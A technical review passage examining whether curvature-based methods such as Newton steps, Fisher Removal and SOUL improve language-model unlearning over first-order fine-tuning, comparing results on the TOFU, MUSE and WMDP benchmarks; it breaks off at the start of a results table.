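# Whether curvature information improves language-model unlearning over first-order fine-tuning

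## What unlearning methods optimize and where curvature enters

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. There are several reasons to want this for language models. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. Authors have sued AI companies over copied books, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Deleting a document from the training corpus does not change a model already trained on it, because the document's influence is spread across billions of numerical weights.

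One sure way to remove the influence of unwanted data is to train a new model without it. That is far too expensive to do on request, so researchers usually fine-tune the existing model, continuing its training briefly with a loss that rewards forgetting. Nearly all of this fine-tuning uses only gradients. A smaller group of methods also uses curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Researchers who developed these methods claim that using curvature makes the model forget more or does less damage to its other abilities.

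### The original model and the retrained model

The *original model* is trained on all the data. The *forget set* $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* $D_r$ contains examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The *retrained model* is trained only on the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as fine-tuning the original model until it behaves like the retrained one.

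This target differs from knowing nothing, because a model that never saw a news article can still guess some of what it reported. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about a set of BBC articles and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the true ones. The original model got 63.9 and the retrained model 33.1, so an unlearned model that scores 0 has overshot the target.

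The definition can't be applied to hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore use a sample of relevant papers and hope that forgetting generalizes to the whole subject. Without a retrained model to compare with, they aim for low accuracy on dangerous questions and unchanged accuracy elsewhere.

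### The common objective and its losses

Most methods solve a problem of the following form, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, take as their starting point:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the balance between the two losses. The
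probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $\ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$, but some methods instead penalize drift from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing its negative:

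$$\ell_f^{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

The thought behind it is that training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should run that training backwards. Add the retain loss and the result is gradient difference, or GradDiff:

$$\ell^{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

Preference optimization (PO), in the sense that the unlearning literature gives it, trains the model to give a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ such as "I don't know" to every prompt in the forget set:

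$$\ell_f^{\text{PO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)].$$

This is plain supervised training on new answers, and its loss cannot fall below zero. But it teaches a habit of refusing, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also refuse commonsense questions.

Gradient ascent has no such lower bound on its loss. As the probability of the old answer approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the optimizer can always lower the loss by making an already forgotten answer even less probable. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, the gradient from an already unlearned example keeps a constant size, so the weights keep moving. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their smallest experiment with fictional authors, gradient ascent forgot best at the sixth gradient step and then collapsed, and on larger forget sets the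 models ended up producing gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a method for training on human preferences between two answers. It drops the preferred answer and keeps the rejected one:

$$\ell_f^{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + \rho^\beta)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta > 0$ sets how soon the pressure eases. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the difference. However small the ratio $\rho$ gets, the logarithm stays above zero, so the loss has a floor. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent times a weight for each example,

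$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$ the brake comes on late: the probability of the whole answer has to fall by a factor of ten billion before the weight drops to 0.18. For an answer of 50 tokens (word pieces) that is less drastic than it sounds, since each token need only fall to about 63% of its old probability. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO's gradient turns into that of gradient ascent.

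The weight $W$ depends only on the ratio to the original model. An answer that the original model knew by heart and one that it barely knew get the same push at the start. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call this a reference model bias and remove the reference model. Their variant, SimNPO, uses the average log-probability per token. In the notation of *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), with the average written out, its loss is

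$$\ell_f^{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

with $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ a margin. This loss cannot fall below zero either.

The usual method for unlearning hazardous knowledge is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). At one chosen layer, it pushes the model's activations for hazardous text toward a random direction, while a squared penalty keeps its activations for harmless text close to the original model's. Li and colleagues first described a close relative, CUT, which takes its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic.

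### Gradient, Hessian, Fisher information and K-FAC

The gradient of a loss $L$ is the list of its slopes, one for each weight: $g = \nabla_\theta L$. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, which records how the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. Together they predict what a small change $\delta$ of the weights does to the loss:

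$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

For the retain loss, the middle term of this expansion drops out because training has brought the original model close to a minimum, where the gradient is nearly zero. The damage that unlearning does to the retain set is therefore approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H_r \delta$, where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. The best argument for using curvature is that it determines this damage for a given update $\delta$.

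A model with two weights shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the retain loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the forget loss rises equally fast along both. A gradient step moves both weights by the same amount. A step along $H_r^{-1} g_f$, where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss and $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget loss, moves almost entirely along the second weight. For the same rise in the forget loss, it raises the retain loss about 1/25 as much. An inverse Hessian times a gradient is also the core of the Newton step, the classical second-order update, and of influence unlearning, which is meant to reach the retrained model in one such step.

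In practice, the approximation holds only for small changes, and a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Unlearning adds another problem. Gradient ascent minimizes the negative of a training loss, which flips the signs of both the gradient and the Hessian. The two signs cancel in a Newton step, so an exact Newton step on the gradient-ascent loss is identical to one on the ordinary training loss. Near a minimum of the training loss, this step moves the model back toward the answers it was supposed to forget. A second-order unlearning method therefore has to choose which loss's curvature to use, and it needs a curvature estimate that stays positive.

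Fisher information supplies such an estimate. It averages products of gradients of the log-probability:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)^\top\right].$$

The Fisher information matrix needs only first derivatives, never gives negative curvature, and approximates the Hessian of the training loss for a model that fits its data well. Many implementations save effort by taking $y$ from the data set instead of sampling it from the model, which gives the empirical Fisher. This shortcut is safest where the model predicts the data well, but unlearning deliberately makes the model predict the forget set badly.

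The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so practical methods simplify further. The diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight,

$$H \approx \operatorname{diag}(h_1, \dots, h_n),$$

and turns the Newton step into a division of each slope $g_i$ by its own $h_i$. It is cheap, and it ignores all interaction between weights. In the two-weight example it works perfectly, because the steep direction lies exactly along one weight. Turn the steep direction by 45 degrees, so that the loss rises sharply when both weights grow together, and both diagonal entries become 50.5. The diagonal estimate then contains no trace of the flat direction.

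Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps part of the interaction. In a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently and writes the layer's block of the Fisher matrix as

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^\top],$$

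where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ builds a large matrix out of two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs the full block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, and the two factors together have 34 million. Inverting the factors separately inverts the whole. K-FAC still ignores interactions between layers.

### The objective and the optimizer are separate choices

The objective is the loss to be minimized, and the optimizer is the procedure that minimizes it. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same optimizer can be used with many objectives. GradDiff with AdamW, GradDiff with a second-order optimizer, and NPO with AdamW are three different methods, and only a comparison of the first two shows whether curvature helps. If PO with a second-order optimizer outperforms gradient ascent with AdamW, PO's bounded loss may explain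 the entire difference.

AdamW, the usual baseline, is a first-order method that is similar in part to second-order ones. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of that gradient's past squares, and this average resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. AdamW therefore already adapts the step size for each weight, which makes it harder for a second-order method to beat than plain gradient descent with a single learning rate.

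An objective's effect also depends on the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Their theorem about NPO's slow drift concerns plain gradient descent, where the step shrinks with the gradient. Under AdamW, if the forget gradients all shrink together, AdamW's division by their recent magnitude largely restores the step size. NPO's stability in the experiments, which used AdamW, probably comes partly from the uneven weights across examples, the retain loss and the falling learning rate.

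Tuning also affects the comparison. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried a few learning rates for their baselines and settled on $10^{-5}$ with AdamW. Zhang and colleagues reused that rate, and Lee and colleagues also followed the earlier work. A new optimizer needs its own learning rate. If its inventors search for a good one but leave AdamW at the inherited value, the comparison reflects that search as well as the curvature. The stopping point matters as much. Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the epoch (one pass through the forget set) where it forgets best. Lee and colleagues stop at the first epoch in which performance on the retain set drops below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs.

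### Three uses of curvature

Methods in this literature put curvature to work in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Some unlearning methods divide the gradient by a curvature estimate, so that the weights move less in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Influence unlearning does this once, using an approximate inverse Hessian. SOUL (Jia et al.) does it at every step with Sophia, an optimizer that uses a diagonal curvature estimate.

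Other methods aim to end training in a flat region, where the forget loss stays low even if someone later changes the weights slightly. They don't constrain the path the optimizer takes to get there. The main tool, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), trains against the worst small change to the weights and never computes a Hessian. Lang and colleagues classify SAM-based unlearning as a change to the forget loss, so under their classification a gain from SAM counts as a gain from the objective, even though curvature motivates the method.

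The remaining group of methods estimates the curvature of the retain loss and restricts the update to directions along which that loss hardly changes. In the two-weight example, this means freezing the first weight. The restriction protects the retain set only as far as the estimate is accurate, and it can block forgetting if the knowledge to be forgotten depends on the same directions as the knowledge worth keeping.

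### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks carry most of the evidence.

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | Invented authors | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity |
| Forget set | 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs | 0.8 million tokens (News) | Biology papers from PubMed, documents from GitHub |
| Retain set | The other invented authors | Other BBC articles, or a Harry Potter fan wiki | Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles |
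| Score for forgetting | Statistical closeness to the retrained model | Recited text, answered questions, traces of membership | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, chance being 25% |
| Retrained model | Yes | Yes | No |

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 author profiles that GPT-4 made up, with 20 questions and answers each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on this data, and a retrained model takes little compute to produce. The tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

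Its measure of forgetting needs care. For each question $q$ in the forget set, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style, and compute the *truth ratio*

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

which is low when the model still favours the truth. They compute $R$ on the forget set for the unlearned model and for the retrained model, which gives two distributions. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares these two by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, $D = \sup_r |F_U(r) - F_R(r)|$. *Forget quality is the p-value of this test.* A value above 0.05 means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, and a value near zero means that it can.

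The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap $D$. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula of Maini and colleagues gives $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$. With the 40 questions of the smallest task, a gap of 0.3 gives a p-value of 0.055, which passes. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues sample, the same gap gives about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across tasks of different sizes. Also, two models with p-values of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$ both fail, even though the difference looks huge on a chart.

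Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish gives similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the retrained model and earn a high forget quality. They therefore pair forget quality with *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which is low if any one of them is near zero. The nine numbers are the probability of the right answer, the generated answer's overlap with the right answer, and a truth-ratio score, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. None of their four baselines forgot well while keeping a usable level of utility. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO with a retain loss was the only method in their comparison to keep forget quality above 0.05 on the 20-author task while preserving most of the utility.

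MUSE uses real text and 7-billion-parameter models. The News half takes BBC articles from after August 2023, which the base model cannot have seen. The Books half takes the Harry Potter series, to which Lee and colleagues give 1.1 million tokens in one table and 3.3 million in another. *VerbMem* measures how closely the model continues a passage once it has the opening words, and *KnowMem* how closely its answers to questions match the true ones. KnowMem on the retain set serves as the utility score. *PrivLeak* asks whether an attacker could detect that the forget set was ever in the training data. The attacker uses the model's probabilities to separate forget examples from unseen ones, and the success of the attack, as an area under the ROC curve (AUC), goes into

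$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A score of zero is ideal. A large negative score means too little forgetting, and a large positive one means the loss on the forget set is suspiciously high. MUSE also measures how well the model keeps its utility with larger forget sets and over several successive removal requests.

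No single metric means much alone. On News, plain gradient ascent came closer to the ideal PrivLeak than the other seven methods, at 5.2%, and scored 0 on VerbMem and KnowMem. But its utility was also 0, meaning the model had stopped working. NPO with a retain loss kept a utility of 40.5, against 55.0 for the retrained model, and almost stopped reciting the articles. It still scored 54.6 on questions about them, far above the retrained model's 33.1.

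WMDP tests knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Li and colleagues count 4,157 expert-written questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, while later descriptions count 3,668. Unlearning experiments use the biology and cybersecurity subjects. Researchers check for damage to the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The protocol has hardly changed since. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP corpora, Wikitext and MMLU, with RMU as the main baseline.

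On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT reduced biology accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and cybersecurity accuracy from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, accuracy dropped sharply on the neighbouring MMLU subjects of virology and computer security. One baseline, selective synaptic dampening, already used curvature. This method, which came from work on image classifiers, shrinks the weights whose diagonal Fisher information is much higher on the forget set than on the rest of the data. It reduced biology accuracy only to 55.2% and lowered MMLU to 41.5%. Li and colleagues ran this baseline against their own method, so the result is weak evidence about curvature in general, but it does show that using a diagonal Fisher estimate does not guarantee good unlearning.

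### Relearning, quantization and probing

The benchmark scores measure a model right after unlearning. Three further tests check whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

*Relearning* continues training the unlearned model, usually on a small part of the forget set, and checks whether the rest comes back. If facts outside the relearning data return, the model had not lost them. Lang and colleagues formulate relearning as finding a weight change $\delta$, starting from the unlearned weights, that lowers the loss on the relearning data, and they typically fix the number of steps, for example at 100. A variant trains on retain data from the same distribution as the forget set.

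*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can undo unlearning even when nobody intends it to. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 125 steps at $10^{-5}$, about what ten epochs on TOFU's largest forget set take, shift it by little more than 0.001. If a layer's weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05, 4 bits give 16 levels almost 0.007 apart, and most weights will round to the same level as before unlearning. Both tests change the weights only slightly, so a flat region around the unlearned model ought to help against them.

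*Probing* tests for remaining knowledge without changing the weights. A researcher trains a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to predict the right answer. If the classifier succeeds where the model's own output fails, the model still contains the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained such probes at every layer of their unlearned models, using half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. However, Li and colleagues report that the same unlearning method, CUT, does not prevent relearning, in which someone who has the weights trains the hazardous knowledge back in.

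## One-step Newton removal tested on language models

The oldest way to use curvature for unlearning is to take a single Newton-like step from the original model toward the retrained one. This works very well for simple statistical models, but the results for language models are much weaker, and it is often hard to tell whether curvature contributed to them.

### The Newton step and the influence formula

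The loss on all the training data is the sum of a retain part and a forget part, $L = L_r + L_f$. If training has reached a minimum $\theta_o$ of $L$, the gradient of $L$ is zero there, so $\nabla L_r(\theta_o) = -g_f$, where $g_f = \nabla L_f(\theta_o)$.

The retrained model minimizes $L_r$ alone. A Newton step on $L_r$ heads for that minimum:

$$\theta_{\text{Newton}} = \theta_o - H_r^{-1}\nabla L_r(\theta_o) = \theta_o + H_r^{-1} g_f.$$

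If $L_r$ is quadratic, this gives the retrained model exactly. The update is a descent step on the retain loss, although the formula looks like gradient ascent on the forget set with the step reshaped by curvature. The Hessian sets the step length, so there is no learning rate.

The influence formula is a cheaper relative from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Instead of deleting the forget set at once, turn its weight down from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$ and ask how the minimum starts to move. The moving minimum satisfies $\nabla L_r + (1-\varepsilon)\nabla L_f = 0$. Differentiating at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,d\theta/d\varepsilon = g_f$, where $H = H_r + H_f$ is the Hessian of the full loss. Extending that initial speed all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$ gives

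$$\theta_{\text{influence}} = \theta_o + H^{-1} g_f.$$

The influence formula and the Newton step differ only in which Hessian they invert. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that the influence formula can reuse one inverse for every removal request, while the Newton step needs a new one for each forget set. The influence formula is far more common at scale because it avoids these repeated inversions.

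### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, with retain loss $\tfrac12(10a^2 + 0.1b^2)$ and forget loss $\tfrac12((a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2)$. The retain loss rises steeply as $a$ moves away from zero but only slightly as $b$ does, while the forget loss is lowest when both weights are 1.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 |
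| Retrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence formula | 0.008 | 0.826 | 0.034 |
| Plain ascent until $b$ is correct | −9 | 0 | 405 |

At the original model, the forget gradient is $(-0.909, -0.091)$. The Newton step divides these entries by the retain curvatures, 10 and 0.1, to get $(-0.091, -0.909)$, and reaches the retrained model exactly.

The influence formula divides by the full curvatures, 11 and 1.1, and moves both weights by −0.083, which is 91% of the distance $a$ needs but only 9% of the distance $b$ needs. When the curvature matrices are diagonal, the formula moves each weight a fraction $h_r/(h_r + h_f)$ of the distance it needs, where $h_r$ and $h_f$ are the retain and forget curvatures. It falls short in directions where most of the curvature comes from the forget set, which are the directions that hold what the model learned only from that set. This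 happens because the minimum moves slowly at first and then fast as the forget set's weight is reduced. With 90% of that weight gone, $b$ is still at 0.5.

Plain gradient ascent has the opposite problem. Its gradient is ten times larger for $a$ than for $b$, although $b$ needs to move ten times as far. No single learning rate corrects both weights, since one that corrects $a$ leaves $b$ at 0.9, and one that corrects $b$ pushes $a$ to −9. AdamW would do much less harm because it roughly evens out the step sizes. Moving both weights by the same amount until $b$ reaches zero puts $a$ at about −0.8, with a retain loss of 3.3. The example is therefore strong evidence against plain ascent but weaker evidence against AdamW, the usual baseline.

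### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes the original model is at a minimum of the training loss, but language-model training usually stops before the gradient vanishes. The retain gradient is then no longer the negative of the forget gradient, and the formula leaves out a term $H_r^{-1}\nabla L$, which is largest where the retain loss is flat.

The Newton step also requires the retain loss to be close to quadratic between the original model and the retrained one. A network retrained from new random weights may end up far from the original in parameter space. No local formula can then reach it, and the best possible result is a model near the original that behaves like the retrained one.

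The Hessian must be invertible, with positive curvature. A model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on a few thousand question-answer pairs, has a huge number of directions in which the loss has no curvature. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The two-weight example shows the drawback. Setting $\lambda = 1$ turns the retain curvatures 10 and 0.1 into 11 and 1.1, so the damped Newton step matches the influence formula and leaves $b$ at 0.826.

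The influence formula also assumes that the removal is small, because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change. But TOFU's largest task removes a tenth of the fine-tuning data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it misses interactions between them. If two documents state the same fact, deleting only one changes little, so the sum predicts that deleting both will also change little, even though that may erase the fact. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the sum can also hide opposing effects that cancel.

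The theory predicts well when the loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima other than the global one. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regression on image, text and audio features, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the model to measure the actual change. The Newton step predicted the change closely. The influence formula usually underestimated it, and by more when there were fewer examples relative to the number of weights.

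Their later analysis quantifies this for logistic regression. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $k$ the number removed and $d$ the number of weights. The typical error of the Newton step grows like $kd/n^2$, and when $d$ is much larger than $k$, the influence formula's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. The theorem requires $k$ and $d$ to be far below $\sqrt{n}$. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling outside that range, but a language model has $d$ far above $\sqrt{n}$, and its training loss is not convex.

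In an early test, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) compared an inverse-Hessian update with a first-order update, which multiplies the gradient difference between the corrected and the original data by a tuned rate. The inverse-Hessian update performed clearly better on logistic regression. On three of four datasets, it left a gradient after unlearning about ten times smaller than any other method did.

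They then trained a small recurrent network of 3.3 million weights on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number planted in the text. To measure how well the network remembered the number they used *exposure*,

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |Q| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s),$$

where the rank is the position of the sequence $s$ when the model orders all sequences in a set $Q$ from most to least likely. Memorized text ranks near the top and has a high exposure. Both updates brought the exposure from between 43 and 109 down to practically zero. The second-order update kept slightly more accuracy when many passages had to change, but the first-order update was far faster, and Warnecke and colleagues judged it the better trade-off for this network.

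### Fisher Removal and Fisher Forgetting

In March 2024 Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, brought the Newton step to transformer language models. Their first algorithm, Fisher Removal, is

$$\theta' = \theta + \gamma\,\hat F^{-1} g_f, \qquad \hat F = \lambda I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j g_j^\top,$$

where $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are gradients on the retain set. $\hat F$ is a damped empirical Fisher matrix, with $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1024$. Gu and colleagues never build it and then invert it. They start from the inverse of $\lambda I$ and correct the inverse for one gradient at a time:

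$$\hat F_j^{-1} = \hat F_{j-1}^{-1} - \frac{\hat F_{j-1}^{-1} g_j\, g_j^\top \hat F_{j-1}^{-1}}{m + g_j^\top \hat F_{j-1}^{-1} g_j}.$$

To fit this in memory, the algorithm keeps only blocks of 48 by 48 weights along the diagonal and ignores all interaction between blocks. It takes one such step for each batch of the forget set.

In the derivation, the Hessian alone sets the step length, so $\gamma$ would be 1. Setting $\gamma = 2.5\times10^{-4}$ instead turns the Newton step into preconditioned gradient ascent with a learning rate that must be tuned.

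The milder algorithm, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise:

$$\theta' = \theta + (\mu\sigma^2)^{1/4}\,\hat F^{-1/4} \odot M,$$

where $M$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The noise is weaker where the retain loss is sharply curved. The forget gradient $g_f$ does not occur in this formula at all. The forget set only determines how many times the algorithm adds noise, so any forgetting comes from blurring whatever the retain set does not hold in place. With $\mu = \sigma = 10^{-3}$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of at most about 0.006.

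Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on GPT-Neo and OPT, an open model family from Meta, in sizes of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Each model had been trained on one of four datasets: ARC-Easy (school science questions), Piqa (everyday physical reasoning), MathQA (word problems) or Lambada (guessing the last word of a passage). The task was to forget 128 training examples, or 256 in two rounds.

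The first-order baselines were gradient ascent on the forget set and one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The experiment didn't test GradDiff or any other loss with a retain term, so it compares a method that uses the retain set, through its Fisher matrix, with gradient ascent, which doesn't.

Gu and colleagues measured exposure by ranking each forget example against 1,000 sequences from European Court of Human Rights documents. The highest possible exposure is therefore about 10, and a fall of 1 means the example's rank number has doubled. The table gives results for the two larger OPT models on two datasets. Each cell shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in exposure.

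| OPT model, examples removed | Retraining | Gradient ascent | Fisher Removal | Fisher Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piqa, 1.3B, 128 | −1.5 / −0.05 | −1.0 / −0.03 | −5.1 / −0.84 | −0.4 / −0.01 |
| Piqa, 1.3B, 256 | −0.8 / 0.00 | −17.7 / −4.29 | −8.0 / −5.91 | −0.7 / −0.01 |
| Piqa, 2.7B, 128 | −0.5 / −0.07 | −5.1 / −0.27 | −7.0 / −1.12 | −0.5 / −0.01 |
| Piqa, 2.7B, 256 | −0.5 / −0.02 | −18.5 / −5.57 | −12.6 / −3.40 | −1.1 / −0.02 |
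| Lambada, 1.3B, 128 | +1.9 / −0.76 | −28.7 / −0.23 | −2.7 / −0.48 | −1.3 / −0.13 |
| Lambada, 1.3B, 256 | +2.0 / −0.46 | −58.7 / −4.16 | −24.8 / −1.51 | −4.3 / −0.18 |
| Lambada, 2.7B, 128 | −1.1 / −0.29 | −61.6 / −3.76 | −2.6 / −0.25 | −0.6 / −0.05 |
| Lambada, 2.7B, 256 | −0.3 / −1.25 | −61.6 / −4.44 | −60.6 / −1.18 | −3.2 / −0.11 |

Fisher Removal did best on the 2.7-billion-weight model with 128 Lambada passages removed, where it came close to retraining on both counts while gradient ascent destroyed the model. But a second round of 128 passages destroyed the Fisher Removal model too, with a loss of 60.6 points. The smallest OPT model lost 14 points on Lambada after one round and 49 after two. On Piqa, the three model sizes lost between 5 and 13 points. MathQA barely distinguishes the methods, since neither gradient ascent nor Fisher Removal changed OPT's accuracy by more than about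 1.5 points.

Fisher Removal lowers exposure further than retraining does. Gu and colleagues consider this a stronger guarantee of erasure, but a model that forgets more than the retrained one has overshot the target. On Piqa, retraining hardly changes exposure, while Fisher Removal lowers it by as much as 5.9. With 128 examples removed from the 1.3-billion-weight model, plain gradient ascent came much closer to retraining than Fisher Removal did.

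Fisher Forgetting preserves the model but forgets much less than retraining does. For OPT on Lambada, where retraining lowers exposure noticeably, the noise achieved between a tenth and two fifths of that reduction. On Piqa, its changes of −0.01 or −0.02 are close to retraining's only because retraining changes little there. Its main advantage is that it preserves accuracy over repeated removals. When Gu and colleagues ran further rounds on the smallest GPT-Neo, the model kept its accuracy under Fisher Forgetting but lost it quickly under gradient ascent.

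In a separate experiment, they counted memorized passages. They trained the 125-million-weight models for 15 epochs on medical transcripts or on emails from the energy company Enron, unlearned 128 texts, and then prompted the models with the first ten tokens of each. For OPT on the medical data, the count fell from 15 to 7 with gradient ascent, 4 with Fisher Removal and 7 with Fisher Forgetting. Retraining brought it to 0. The pattern was much the same for the Enron emails. No accuracy figures are given for these results, so Fisher Removal's lower count could have come from a more destructive update. Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise without using the forget gradient, removed as many medical passages as gradient ascent did. Memorized text of this kind seems easy to disrupt, so removing some of it is weak evidence that an update was well targeted.

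### How much of this comes from curvature

Gu and colleagues chose $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by grid search but fixed the rate for gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-5}$, the learning rate of the original training, so Fisher Removal's step size was tuned and gradient ascent's was not. They did vary every method's coefficients for the smallest OPT model on two datasets, but they did so to compare unlearning with differentially private training, which adds noise during training to protect individual examples. They drew no conclusion from these results about how gradient ascent compares with Fisher Removal.

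There is also reason to doubt that $\hat F$ has much effect when $\lambda = 1$. The curvatures in the empirical Fisher matrix sum to the average squared norm of the gradients. If the retain gradients have a norm of 10, which would be rather large for a trained model, that sum is 100. Then at most 100 of the 125 million directions in the smallest model can have a curvature above the damping constant of 1. In nearly all the others, $\hat F$ is close to the identity matrix, so dividing by it changes almost nothing. By this arithmetic, Fisher Removal is close to plain gradient ascent at five times the baseline's rate.

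The measurements do not fit that account neatly. If Fisher Removal were just gradient ascent at five times the rate, it should have done more damage than the ascent baseline, but on Lambada with the larger models it did far less. Gu and colleagues also compared the distribution of last-layer weights with that of a retrained GPT-Neo. The divergence was about 1.2 million after gradient ascent and 425 after Fisher Removal. Perhaps the gradients were much larger than assumed here, so that curvature did matter. The ascent baseline may also have used AdamW, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient. Running Fisher Removal with $\hat F$ replaced by the identity, at several values of $\gamma$, would show whether curvature made the difference.

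### An influence step on TOFU

Jia and colleagues tested the influence formula, with the full-loss Hessian, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They used the largest of TOFU's three forget sets.

| | Original model | Influence step | SOUL |
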